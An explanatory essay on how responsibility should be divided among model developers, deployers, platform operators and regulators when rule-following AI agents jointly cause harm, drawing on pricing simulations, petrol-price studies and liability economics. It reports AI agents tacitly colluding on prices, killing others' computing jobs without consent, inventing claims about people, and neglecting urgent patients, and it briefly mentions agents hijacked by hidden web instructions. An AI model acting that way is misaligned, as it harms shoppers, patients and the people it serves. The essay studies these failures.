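# Who should be responsible when rule-following AI agents cause harm together: developers, deployers, platform operators or regulators

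## What does it mean to be responsible for a collective outcome, and who are the candidates?

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to plan a step, act through software tools, observe the result and repeat. Companies use such agents to write code, answer customers and process claims, and some retailers let similar software set their prices. When different companies' agents interact, they can together cause harm that none of them would cause alone, even if none of them breaks a rule. Lawyers, engineers and officials disagree about who should be responsible for that harm.

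Suppose ten sellers offer the same kitchen appliances on an online marketplace. Each uses a pricing agent instructed only to maximize profit. No seller tells its agent to collude, and the agents exchange no messages. Every few hours, each agent checks the other sellers' prices and how its own last price affected sales, then posts a new price. Over some weeks, every agent learns that if it undercuts the others, they match the cut and everyone's margin shrinks, but if it raises its price, the others often follow. Prices therefore rise and settle well above the competitive level, and shoppers pay the difference. Economists call this tacit collusion because the sellers keep prices high without any agreement or communication.

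This case is adapted from one in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government. Language-model agents have already behaved this way in simulation. In the original case, the marketplace's terms forbid sellers and their agents to collude on price, so a strict reader could say that the agents broke a contract. Here the terms forbid only agreements between sellers, so prices are just as high but nobody has broken any rules.

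### The four candidates

Four parties are closely enough involved in this outcome to be held responsible for it. The model developer is the company that trained an agent's language model, and several of the ten agents may well run on the same model. The deployer uses an agent for its own purposes, so each of the ten sellers is a deployer. The platform operator, in the example the marketplace company, runs the shared environment where the agents interact. The regulator is a public authority with power over the market, most likely a competition authority.

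In real supply chains, these roles can be shared or combined. For instance, a seller may rent its pricing agent from a specialist vendor. Reid and colleagues treat an organisation and the vendor that runs its agent as jointly deploying one agent, so the vendor counts as a deployer too. A marketplace that also sells its own blenders, with its own pricing agent, is both a platform operator and a deployer.

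Other lists of candidates leave out the platform operator. The January version of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes model developers, agent system providers, tool suppliers, the deploying organisation and its end users in the value chain, but no one who runs a marketplace. IMDA revised the framework on 20 May 2026. The later edition has a separate heading for systemic and multi-agent risks, and it adds case studies on how organisations handle multi-agent systems, according to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

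The case for adding the platform operator gets stronger as companies build platforms only for agents. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on tracing culpability through AI systems, starts with the developer, the user and the agent. It then considers Moltbook, a social network with some 1.5 million AI agents. An agent there may act on strategies it absorbed from thousands of others, each with its own developer and user, and there may be no single person whose choices explain what it did. The paper concedes that its three-party model will probably have to include more parties.

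The agent itself can be ruled out immediately. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) lists it among the parties that might be at fault in a series of case studies, along with its owner, the developers of the software around the model and the company that trained the model. But an agent has no money or career to lose, and its identity may last only as long as the task. Reid and colleagues point out that dismissal and liability, which deter employees, do not deter an agent.

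### When no agent is at fault

An agent is individually compliant if its own conduct, judged alone, breaks no law, contract term or safety rule. Plenty of harm on a marketplace involves agents that are not compliant, and it helps to set that harm aside first.

Sometimes one agent is faulty, as when it misreads a supplier's price list and sells blenders at a tenth of their cost. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) classifies such unintended harm by where the failure lies: in the agent, which misinterprets its goal; with the operator, who configures it badly or gives it too much scope; or in the environment, as when a web page carries a hidden instruction that hijacks the agent. Even in a hijacking, the operator's account remains responsible for the session, and the attacker is the immediate cause.

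In other cases, one agent's error spreads to others. In IMDA's supply-chain example, one agent invents a stock figure, and the agents downstream order far too much or far too little. On the marketplace, one agent might post an absurd price and nine others might take it for the going rate. The damage is wide, and people may disagree about who should have caught the mistake, but the harm still started with a particular mistake.

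The case of the ten pricing agents is different because no part is faulty. Each agent is compliant, and the harm arises only from their combination. The same IMDA framework distinguishes this from the spreading error. In its example, factory agents that manage machines and stock coordinate towards a production goal and cause a bottleneck that nobody planned. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) calls agent behaviour "deviant" when it departs from what people expect of a well-functioning system, even if it violates no formal rule. Its illustration is two agents that distort prices on an online marketplace "without explicit illegality". It also distinguishes harm that people design into a group of agents, which someone intended, from harm that emerges unplanned, for which responsibility is what Campedelli calls "diffuse". The term "collective harm" is best kept for unplanned harm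 with no faulty part.

Sellers who told their agents to maximise profit, without mentioning fair dealing, still complied with the rules in force. A sceptic will call them careless, because the instruction looks much like the badly configured agent described earlier. The objection has some merit, since some collective harm would become ordinary fault if the law required sellers to foresee where such instructions lead. But it's hard to write that rule for one seller at a time, because each agent looked at its rivals' prices and set its own, as petrol stations do when they can see a competitor across the road.

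Reid and colleagues distinguish three reasons an investigator may fail to trace a harm to its source. First, the record may be incomplete. For example, if each seller keeps its own logs and nobody can combine them, the investigator sees only a small part of what happened. Second, the record may be complete, but the decisive step may be hidden among thousands of price changes. Third, there may be no decisive step because the harm resulted from many individually reasonable actions. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, and harm of this kind can be traced only to the whole set of participants.

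Better record-keeping, they argue, deals with everything except diffuse causation. That seems right for missing logs, but a little optimistic for complete logs that nobody knows how to interpret. An investigator with a perfect log of the marketplace could read every price and every line of reasoning, and find that ten agents had each studied the market and charged what it would bear. If any one of them were removed, the other nine would probably still keep prices up.

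Some writers conclude that at this point nobody is responsible. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that nobody manufactures the combination of agents, so nobody reaches the threshold of culpability and the victims have no one to hold to account. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by treating agents as parties that make promises to one another. It says that when there are many agents, the chain of responsibility may have no unique end, and people will be instinctively tempted to find a human scapegoat.

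Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They agree that no single agent may be fully responsible for what a group does, but they point to company law, which holds a firm liable as one entity so that courts don't have to divide responsibility among its employees. This is a good precedent for agents that already belong to one organisation. But the ten sellers are rivals with no shared bank account or board, and none of them agreed to join anything. Before a court could treat them as one entity, someone would have to create it, and the sellers have no reason to do so voluntarily.

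Reid and colleagues suggest a more modest solution, in which accountability can attach to roles assigned beforehand and so doesn't depend entirely on finding a decisive actor afterwards. Who can sensibly take on such a role depends first on where the agents interact.

### Three settings

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings according to the least governance shared by any two agents in an interaction. The ten pricing agents would look quite different in each setting.

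Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Suppose a single retailer owned all ten shops. It could read every log, rewrite every instruction and switch off every agent the same afternoon. Deployer and platform operator would be the same company, and the question of who should answer would hardly come up. (A company that sets its own prices isn't colluding with anyone, either.)

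Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment under common rules, which the participants agree among themselves or a mediating company sets. The marketplace is governed this way. Each seller governs its own agent and can't look inside the other nine. The marketplace company sets the terms of entry, runs the systems that carry prices and orders, and can remove a seller. Control is therefore split, and most of the argument about responsibility is over how to divide the duties to match.

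An open environment has no common authority. The same ten sellers now trade from their own websites, and their agents read one another's public pages. No shared terms apply, and nobody can suspend anybody. The platform operator, which was best placed to watch all ten at once, is no longer a candidate. The remaining candidates are the deployers, the model developers and a regulator with general powers, along with any standards the participants choose to adopt. Reid and colleagues describe the infrastructure for such standards, including registries of agent identity and reputation, as largely immature.

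A company can also move from one setting to another without noticing. For example, a shop builds a service agent to talk to human customers and reasonably thinks of it as a system under its sole control. If some customers then send their own agents to talk to it, the shop shares a system with agents it doesn't govern, without ever having decided to.

### What owning the outcome involves

Being responsible for something can mean having caused it, having the job of looking after it, or having to make good the loss. Someone can be responsible in one sense but not another, as when a town council has to clear snow it did not cause. When many agents contribute to a harm, asking who caused it doesn't help, because they all did. That leaves the other two meanings, under which being responsible for a collective harm means having at least one of four duties.

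| Duty | What it requires in the marketplace | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Notice that ten prices rise together and stay up | Each seller for its own agent's reasoning; the marketplace for the pattern across sellers |
| Stop | Withdraw or suspend agents, or slow down price changes | A seller for one agent; the marketplace for all ten; a regulator by order |
| Report | Tell those who can act, and perhaps the shoppers | Sellers to the marketplace; the marketplace to the regulator |
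| Pay | Refund shoppers, or pay into a fund or a fine | Any of the three private layers, alone or in shares |

These duties need not fall to the same party, and in the worked example by Reid and colleagues they are divided. When monitoring of an agent's reasoning reveals the logic of matched prices, the seller must inform the marketplace and withdraw the agent. If that fails, the marketplace's own monitoring detects the matching price rises across sellers, and an automatic circuit breaker suspends the agents involved. Both sides therefore monitor the agents and have some power to stop them, while the sellers do the reporting. Nobody in the example refunds the shoppers. That may be because the example is about technical and organisational control, but it is a large gap, since the shoppers are the ones who lost money.

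A single rule for every case can hide gaps like this one. Under IMDA's January framework, organisations that deploy agents remain accountable for what those agents do. This rule is sound for a single agent, and it stops a seller from blaming the software. In the marketplace, however, it leaves nobody accountable for the price level, because each of the ten sellers answers only for its own agent, which did nothing wrong.

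Dividing the duties creates problems because they depend on one another. A marketplace that spots the harmful pattern but has no right to suspend anyone can only send warnings. A regulator with full power to stop the harm may learn of it a year late if no one has to report it. The duty to pay for the harm is an exception, because a party can pay without having monitored or stopped anything, as insurers do.

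Four tests help decide which layer should carry which duty. The first is visibility, meaning whether a party can see the harm as it forms. A seller can read its own agent's reasoning and nine public prices, while the marketplace sees every price and every sale but not, by default, why any agent chose its price. The second is power to act, meaning whether the party could do something about the harm, how fast, and with how much harm to bystanders. The marketplace can suspend ten agents in minutes, but a model developer that changes its model changes it for every customer, and most of them don't sell blenders.

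The test of incentive concerns what a party stands to gain or lose from the harm. It matters for all four duties, and it raises a problem in this example. Reid and colleagues note that, unlike most failures they study, collusion usually profits the organisation that deploys the agent. They conclude that the shared rules must require sellers to do their own monitoring. If the marketplace takes a percentage of each sale, it also earns more per sale when prices rise, at least until shoppers start to leave.

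Ability to pay means having enough money to compensate the people harmed. Some of the ten sellers may be large retailers. Others may be individuals with a rented warehouse, who could monitor the agent carefully, report on time, and still be unable to refund customers for a month of overcharges.

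## What harm have rule-following agents been shown to cause together?

Most of the evidence on collective harm comes from simulations, because few companies have yet let their language-model agents deal with other companies' agents. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues described agents as "beginning to interact" across organisations, so such deployments were probably still rare.

Groups of AI agents have done some damage outside the laboratory. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) mentions a swarm of agents that hijacked a public wiki. But hijacking a website breaks rules, so such incidents are poor evidence about agents that follow them. The best field evidence on rule-following software concerns an older kind of program that sets petrol prices.

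### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The software, which doesn't use a language model, learns from past prices, sales and costs, tracks competitors' prices and keeps adjusting the station's own. According to the vendors, most customers let it change prices without human approval.

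Germany collects almost every price change at its stations, so the researchers had excellent price data, but they had to infer which stations used the software. Clark and Ershov (2023), in a shorter article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, explain that the team looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures shifted within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017, when vendors were promoting the product.

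Stations that buy such software may differ from those that don't, for example by having better managers. To account for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption of the software from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted it, reasoning that head offices help pay for new technology.

Clark and Ershov report that adopting pricing algorithms raised fuel stations' margins, the gap between what a station charges and what the fuel costs it, by roughly 15%. Stations with no local competitor had no such gain. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted, by almost 40% compared with places where none had. Better demand forecasting is an unlikely explanation, because it should help a monopolist too. In the markets where every station had adopted, stations also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, while their response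 to price rises didn't change. A station that cut its price could therefore expect to win few extra customers.

The stations seem to have followed the rules. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any of the firms, and they say that a company that adopts pricing software on its own initiative breaks no competition law in most countries. However, the researchers couldn't see whether neighbouring stations had bought the same product. If those stations had, the vendor might have been passing information between them and would be an obvious party to investigate.

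In a town with two stations, either one could apparently have prevented the rise by not adopting, whereas the departure of one of the ten sellers of kitchen appliances would probably change little. But neither station was obliged to hold out, and doing so would have meant giving up the extra margin.

The state also contributed, because its price-disclosure policy gave the software training data and a perfect view of competitors. Regulators do not always help when they intervene, either. In spring 2026 Germany limited petrol stations to one price rise a day, at noon, to protect motorists from an oil shock (The Peninsula, 2026). *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026) compared the weeks before and after the change at about 15,000 stations. Petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, though the effect weakened over time and diesel margins did not change significantly. The data cover stations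 with and without pricing software, so this is evidence about price regulation in general.

### Language-model agents that set prices

Several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative-AI pricing tools, according to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). Nobody has yet measured what such tools do to a whole market, so the evidence comes from simulated shops. In an early example, *Smart Agent-Based Modeling* (2023), two agents that couldn't talk to each other settled on a price of about 7, in a market where competition should have produced 6 and a monopolist would have charged 8.

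Fish and colleagues ran the experiment that later work builds on. Two agents, each acting for one firm, set prices for 300 rounds. After every round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They didn't mention collusion, retaliation or that the competitor was also software.

The researchers compared the results with the competitive price, at which neither firm could earn more by changing its own price alone. They could calculate it exactly because they had written the formula for how shoppers respond. In 42 runs with GPT-4, prices ended up well above the competitive price, and how far above depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. In half the runs, the researchers told agents to avoid actions that "undermine profitability", and profits came close to a monopolist's. In the other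 half, they reminded agents that a lower price usually sells more, and prices rose less. A shop owner could write either instruction without suspecting that it mattered. The 2026 version of the paper reports that the results still hold with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

Two sellers might keep prices high without any agreement because each could lose more than it gains by undercutting the other. Suppose each earns $10,000 a week at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $15,000 that week, but its competitor then cuts its price too and both earn $6,000 a week from then on. The undercutter gains $5,000 once and loses $4,000 in every later week. Keeping the high price is worthwhile if 4,000 × δ/(1 − δ) is at least 5,000, where the discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a seller values next week's profit compared with this week's. This means δ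 must be at least 5/9, or about 0.56. An agent instructed to maximise long-run profit gives heavy weight to future profit, so its δ is high. Fast software makes undercutting even less worthwhile, because the sooner a competitor responds to a price cut, the less the cut earns.

The agents' notes fit this account. Fish and colleagues searched them for mentions of price wars, and nearly all the mentions expressed a wish to avoid one. To test whether the notes affected prices, they rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran it again. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

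It is less certain how much of this would happen in a real market. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran similar simulations with the open-source model DeepSeek-R1 and varied the mix of sellers.

| Sellers in the simulated market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that cares only about immediate profit | 10% |
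| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and one older learning algorithm that keeps adapting | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

On these figures, the ten sellers in the marketplace example would struggle to keep prices up, at least within the length of such an experiment. The example is best read as showing what agents might do in a small market, and many markets are small. Many towns, for instance, have two or three petrol stations. Fish and colleagues also report that their results hold when the firms use different kinds of pricing agent, which is hard to reconcile with the lower prices in the mixed pairs above. The disagreement is partly one of degree, since most of those pairs still charged noticeably more than the competitive price.

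How a seller sets up its agent can matter as much as the number of sellers. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested a more competitive market in which every shopper buys from the cheapest seller. Most conventional algorithms drive prices in such a market close to cost. Language-model agents kept prices high if they saw the full history of everyone's prices and chose a new price every round. Prices fell towards the competitive level when the competing agents instead saw a summary of their own past profits and revised their pricing only every 25 rounds. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who examines only the prompt and the underlying model will miss part of what determines prices.

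In all these experiments, the agents were highly compliant. They followed an ordinary commercial instruction and had no private communication channel. The harm also depends on the agents having separate owners. The simulations leave out the behaviour of real shoppers, who may do more than follow a demand formula.

It's harder to say who could have stopped it. A deployer could choose a less dangerous set-up or tell its agent not to collude. Keppo and colleagues found that agents running on GPT-5-mini responded to such an instruction. But in simulations by Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), reported in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, sellers often drifted into high prices despite a warning, as long as high prices were still profitable and nothing in the environment enforced the warning. Both findings may be right, for different models and prompts. Either way, a seller has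 little reason to write an instruction that lowers its own profit.

The model developer might do better if it knew where the aversion to price wars came from, but Fish and colleagues call that an open question. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) studies how a marketplace can be designed to promote competition among sellers that use an older learning algorithm. One such design ties a seller's prominence to its price.

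### AI speculators

Earlier work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, cited by Fish and colleagues, showed in simulation that speculators in financial markets can also sustain profits above the competitive level. The speculators used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method much older than language models. Gary Gensler pointed to that work as a warning while he chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

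Dou and Goldstein have since studied AI speculators that plan. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports that informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy because a price has been rising. Because this result concerns what such agents could do, it belongs with the simulations and models and is weaker evidence of rule-following harm than the pricing experiments. Human traders who agreed on such a scheme could face legal trouble, and a regulator might well treat the agents' conduct as manipulation even without an agreement. Trading software can also do damage without any strategy, as the 2010 Flash Crash showed, and wealth-management agents built on the same model might all sell at once.

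### Agents that share a limited resource

When pricing agents push prices up, shoppers pay more and the agents' owners profit. When agents compete for a shared resource, they often harm the people they work for, so everyone has a reason to want the problem solved.

GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues, was an early test of whether language-model agents could use a common resource sustainably. Paliskara and colleagues point out that GovSim and similar studies measure outcomes as points in a game. To study outcomes that a user would notice, they built 77 scenarios in which people's requests compete for something scarce. In each scenario, they compared one agent that served everyone with a team of agents, one per person. Only some of the teams could exchange messages.

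The results below are for Claude Opus 5, one of five models in the study, and for teams that could exchange messages.

| What the agents share | Measure | One agent for everyone | A separate agent for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding code before a release | Value of code merged, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
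| A clinic's calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In a fourth environment, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. One person in each group had a particular request, such as eating early to fit a medication schedule. A single agent honoured that request about twice as often as a team of agents did.

Some agents in these simulations behaved badly, so some of the results mix collective harm with ordinary misconduct. Where researchers shared a computing budget, agents running on GPT and Qwen models killed or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. The software allowed this, but most colleagues would object. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs without it. Among the personal assistants, more than half of the Claude teams' runs contained a made-up claim about somebody.

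The Opus 5 results in the computing environment are cleaner evidence. Its agents never took over another person's jobs without consent, yet the team achieved less than half of what a single agent did. One pattern the researchers measured across models was inactivity. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. An agent that waits for others breaks no rule, but valuable jobs never run if most agents wait.

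A similar problem arose in the clinic, where the stakes were higher. Its calendar was full, so an urgent patient could get in only if an agent moved someone's routine appointment. Opus 5 agents often booked the urgent patient on a later day instead. Sonnet 5 agents tended to offer a place on a waiting list, self-care advice or a referral to the emergency department. Each choice looks considerate towards the patient who already had the slot. Missing information was only part of the problem, since at least one Opus 5 agent knew everything relevant by the end in 80% of the cases where the facts were spread over several calls and the patient missed the deadline.

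No single remedy worked everywhere. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent told to maximise the total value of finished work. In groups of four and eight users, teams with a lead did better than the single agent that served everyone. In the clinic, giving every agent a few extra instructions, including one not to fob off urgent patients, raised Opus 5's success rate from about 71% to 95%.

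The personal assistants' failures often occurred because an agent placed the order before reading the other agents' messages. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases without changing anything, 46% succeeded. Giving one lead agent sole control of checkout barely improved this, to 47%, but a software check that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages raised it to 73%.

These remedies need different people to act. A lead agent needs authority over the whole group. Instructing every agent requires either each deployer's consent or a rule that binds all deployers. The operator of the ordering system could add the checkout block on its own. Paliskara and colleagues caution that shared workspaces often arise without anyone in charge, so a group may not have a lead agent.

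The agents serve different users, but those users sometimes belong to the same organisation. Researchers who share a computing budget probably have the same employer, who could put one agent in charge. Patients calling a clinic have no common employer, though the clinic controls the calendar. The scenarios are also designed to make resources scarce, and one agent that knows everybody's requests isn't always a realistic alternative. Other AI models judged whether agents had consented and whether they had invented claims, and those judgments weren't checked against human ones, but the main outcomes came directly from the software's logs.

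In a simulation by Huang and colleagues, agents competed for cheap computing time, and two of them could end up favouring each other in the queue while others waited, without any instruction to do so. This was one of 15 group risks they tested. Several of the others involve agents that withhold or invent facts, so not all of the paper's results concern rule-following agents. But the paper does show that agents can make access unfair by using a queue's own rules, such as a fee that guarantees priority. In that situation, whoever writes the queue's rules can change the outcome most directly.

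### Teams inside one organisation

Agents can do worse together even when they have the same owner. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied groups in which every agent ran on the same model and worked for the same goal. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A manager agent split the work into eight pieces and gave each to a different coding agent. For comparison, a single agent did the whole job.

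The instructions told the agents to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. They couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% at $4,000 each would alone bring the average to $1,080. The agents therefore had to weigh lives against money. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and five points or less with two less capable models.

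More capable models don't always have bigger gaps. When the task was to write a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models lost between 12 and 17. Neither a company that has carefully tested one agent nor the developer that trained the model can predict how a team of the same agents will behave.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of bystanders who each assume that someone else will help. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis program, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to fix the problem once they had noticed. Across models, a single agent scored about 24 points higher than a team. After the researchers accounted for those three behaviours, the difference fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.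 The explanation worked less well for the news recommender.

The coding agents were compliant in that each did the piece of work it had received and left the other pieces alone. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, agents with fixed roles also kept to them and seldom asked for clarification. The sepsis result may not count as harm, because no patient was involved and any program had to miss one of the two targets. The experiment measured a shift towards saving money that the same model would not have made alone.

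A single organisation ran every agent here, so it could clearly have prevented the problem. Several obvious measures didn't reliably help, including a group chat and having agents review each other's work. The most reliable measure combined a written safety specification with a designated safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. A similar role worked in a test where teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, teams with an independent ethics lead scored better on ethics than a single agent did. All the models came from Anthropic's Claude family, so other developers' models may respond differently.

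A safety lead with that much power depends on singular governance, since few rival sellers would let a competitor's agent rewrite their own.

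## By what principles should responsibility be assigned when no one broke a rule?

When nobody is in charge of all the agents, the people who lose money usually have to sue, ordinarily for negligence. They must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A shopper who overpaid for a blender would struggle to show either. The seller gave its agent an ordinary commercial instruction and obeyed the marketplace's terms, so it didn't obviously fail to take reasonable care. And if the other nine agents would have kept the price up anyway, the shopper can't show that this seller's agent made any difference.

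Lawyers and economists have developed several alternatives, mostly for car accidents, defective drugs and polluted rivers. They fit AI agents unevenly.

### Paying without fault

Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, made the classic economic case for it, using the example of driving. Under negligence, drivers who take due care never pay for accidents, so they have no reason to consider the risk to pedestrians when deciding how far to drive, and they drive too much.

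In Shavell's notation, x is the driver's care, y is the amount of driving, a(x, y) is the driver's benefit net of the burden of taking care, and l(x) is the expected loss to pedestrians per unit of driving. Society does best when a(x, y) − y·l(x) is as large as possible. A strictly liable driver pays for every accident and so maximizes the same quantity. Under negligence, a careful driver does not pay for accidents, so he maximizes only a(x, y) and keeps driving until another mile brings no more benefit.

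For a pricing agent, the amount of activity might be the number of products it prices or how often it changes their prices. Frequency matters because Bichler and colleagues got lower prices with a set-up that included less frequent repricing. Under negligence, a court would have to decide how often a reasonable seller changes its prices. Under strict liability, the seller would have to decide how often to change them, and would pay damages if it got this wrong.

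But Shavell's model has one injurer per accident and leaves aside the problem of proving who caused what. It also excludes monopoly power, which is the harm on the marketplace, by assuming that sellers compete.

American courts would also be reluctant to impose strict liability. They generally do so only if an activity is highly dangerous even when people do it with reasonable care, and only if it is uncommon. Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that courts should drop the second requirement. AI agents illustrate the problem, since they would escape strict liability by becoming common, just when their combined behaviour starts to matter. But even without that requirement, pricing agents would probably not qualify, because few judges would consider overcharging comparable to blasting with explosives.

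### Dividing one harm among ten sellers

Even if the law made all ten sellers strictly liable, someone would still have to decide how much each owes. Suppose, for example, that the ten agents together cause $100,000 of harm a month. Each seller can spend $3,000 a month to reduce the harm by $10,000, whatever the others do. If all ten act, they spend $30,000 and prevent $100,000 of harm, for a net gain of $70,000 a month.

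(These numbers suit a wasted computing budget better than an overcharge. Most of what shoppers overpay goes to the sellers, who would lose more than 3 by giving it up.)

Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the whole loss from any one liable party, which can then claim the others' shares from them. This helps shoppers, who need to find only one seller with money, but it does much less to prevent the harm. If ten sellers split a loss of 100 equally, each pays 10. If one of them spends 3 on a safer set-up, the total falls to 90 and its own share falls to 9. No seller acts, because each would be spending 3 to save 1.

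If nine of the sellers are broke, the tenth pays the full 100. It can reduce that to 90 by spending 3, so it does. The other nine still do nothing, and the one careful seller pays 93 in all.

Market-share liability helps plaintiffs who can't identify which company made the product that harmed them. Judith Sindell sued over injuries she blamed on DES, a synthetic oestrogen her mother had taken to prevent a miscarriage. Some 200 companies had sold the drug, and she couldn't tell which of them had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California ruled four to three that she could sue five of them, provided that together they held a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its own share unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills. Justice Richardson objected in dissent that plaintiffs could now collect from companies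 without proof that any of them had even probably caused the injury. The court later held that a maker with 10 percent of national sales did not have a substantial share, so a shopper could hardly rely on the doctrine to sue one of ten equal sellers alone.

In the DES case one company had made the pills, and only the evidence of which one was missing. On the marketplace, even a complete record wouldn't identify a culprit, because there isn't one. A court could still conveniently divide the cost by market share, but the effect on behaviour would depend on whose sales it counted. If shares follow total sales, a careful seller again saves only 1. If only sellers that use pricing agents have to pay, a seller that gives up its agent saves its whole share of 10, but one that keeps the agent and runs it more carefully still saves 1. This second rule would discourage sellers from using agents without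 encouraging them to run agents carefully.

### Why no division works

The economist Bengt Holmström studied teams whose members can see what the team produces but not one another's effort, and who divide the output among themselves by a rule fixed in advance. He proved in 1982 that, at least under fairly standard assumptions, no such rule gets every member to put in the right amount of effort, whether the shares are equal or not.

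*Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004) starts with a short version of the argument, which is easy to adapt to harm. Suppose the total harm is H and seller i pays pᵢ(H). A seller will weigh its precautions correctly only if each extra dollar of total harm costs it a dollar, so the slope of pᵢ must be 1. For ten sellers, the slopes add up to 10. But if the payments only divide the harm, they add up to H, so their slopes must add up to 1. Both can be true only if there is a single seller.

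Border points out that this proves the result only for smooth rules. The full proof also covers rules with jumps. Since nobody knows who slacked, a drop in output must reduce everyone's pay by enough to deter each person from slacking. The pay cuts then add up to far more than the lost output, which is impossible if the rule only divides the output.

Shavell had already found a two-party version of this problem. Drivers will drive the right amount, and pedestrians will walk the right amount, only if each group bears the whole loss from accidents, but no liability rule can make both groups bear it.

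Holmström's solution is to drop the requirement that the members' payments add up to the team's output. In Border's example, each member receives a fixed bonus if the team reaches the efficient output. If it falls short, nobody gets anything and the team loses whatever it did produce.

Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found an exception. If members are afraid enough of large losses, a contract can balance the budget and still produce the right effort. He called his most effective design a "massacre" contract because it punishes every member except one when the team does badly. A legislature seems unlikely to adopt such a rule for shopkeepers.

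### Charging everyone for the whole harm

Farmers whose fertiliser washes into the same river pose a similar problem, because an official can measure the pollution in the river but not how much came from each farm. In *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (1985, published in a journal in 1988), Segerson proposed charging each farm according to the total pollution from all of them. If pollution exceeds a target, every farm pays a rate multiplied by the whole excess. When each extra unit of pollution does the same damage, the right rate for every farm is the full damage from one unit. Segerson also allows a fixed penalty for exceeding the target, either instead of the variable charge or alongside it.

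On the marketplace, each seller would pay for the whole harm. A seller that acts alone reduces its bill from 100 to 90. If the other nine have already acted, it reduces its bill from 10 to 0. Either way, acting costs 3 and saves 10, so all ten sellers act, the harm disappears and none of them has to pay for harm.

Under this scheme, the regulator doesn't need to read any agent's reasoning, and each seller can choose its own remedy, such as a new instruction, slower repricing or a different vendor. But the regulator does need to know how damaging the harm is and, for some versions of the scheme, how each party's precautions affect the total. Segerson expected that to require a separate model of each watershed. A marketplace at least has detailed records of prices and sales.

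The charge can also collect far too much. Suppose each seller can reduce the harm by only 6, still at a cost of 3. All ten still act, but harm of 40 remains, so each owes 40 and together they pay 400. Some might leave the market, including sellers whose business was worth more than the damage. Segerson's target partly solves this. If the regulator sets it at 40, sellers pay only for harm above that level and normally owe nothing. But in the version that also pays subsidies, each seller gets credit for the whole improvement when harm falls below the target. If harm fell to 30 in a lucky month, the public would pay each seller 10, or 100 in total, for an improvement worth 10. Using only the fixed penalty avoids such payments.

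No one who can influence the harm should keep the excess. If the marketplace company collected 400 whenever prices rose, it would have a reason to let them rise. Shoppers should get back what they lost, and the rest could go to the treasury.

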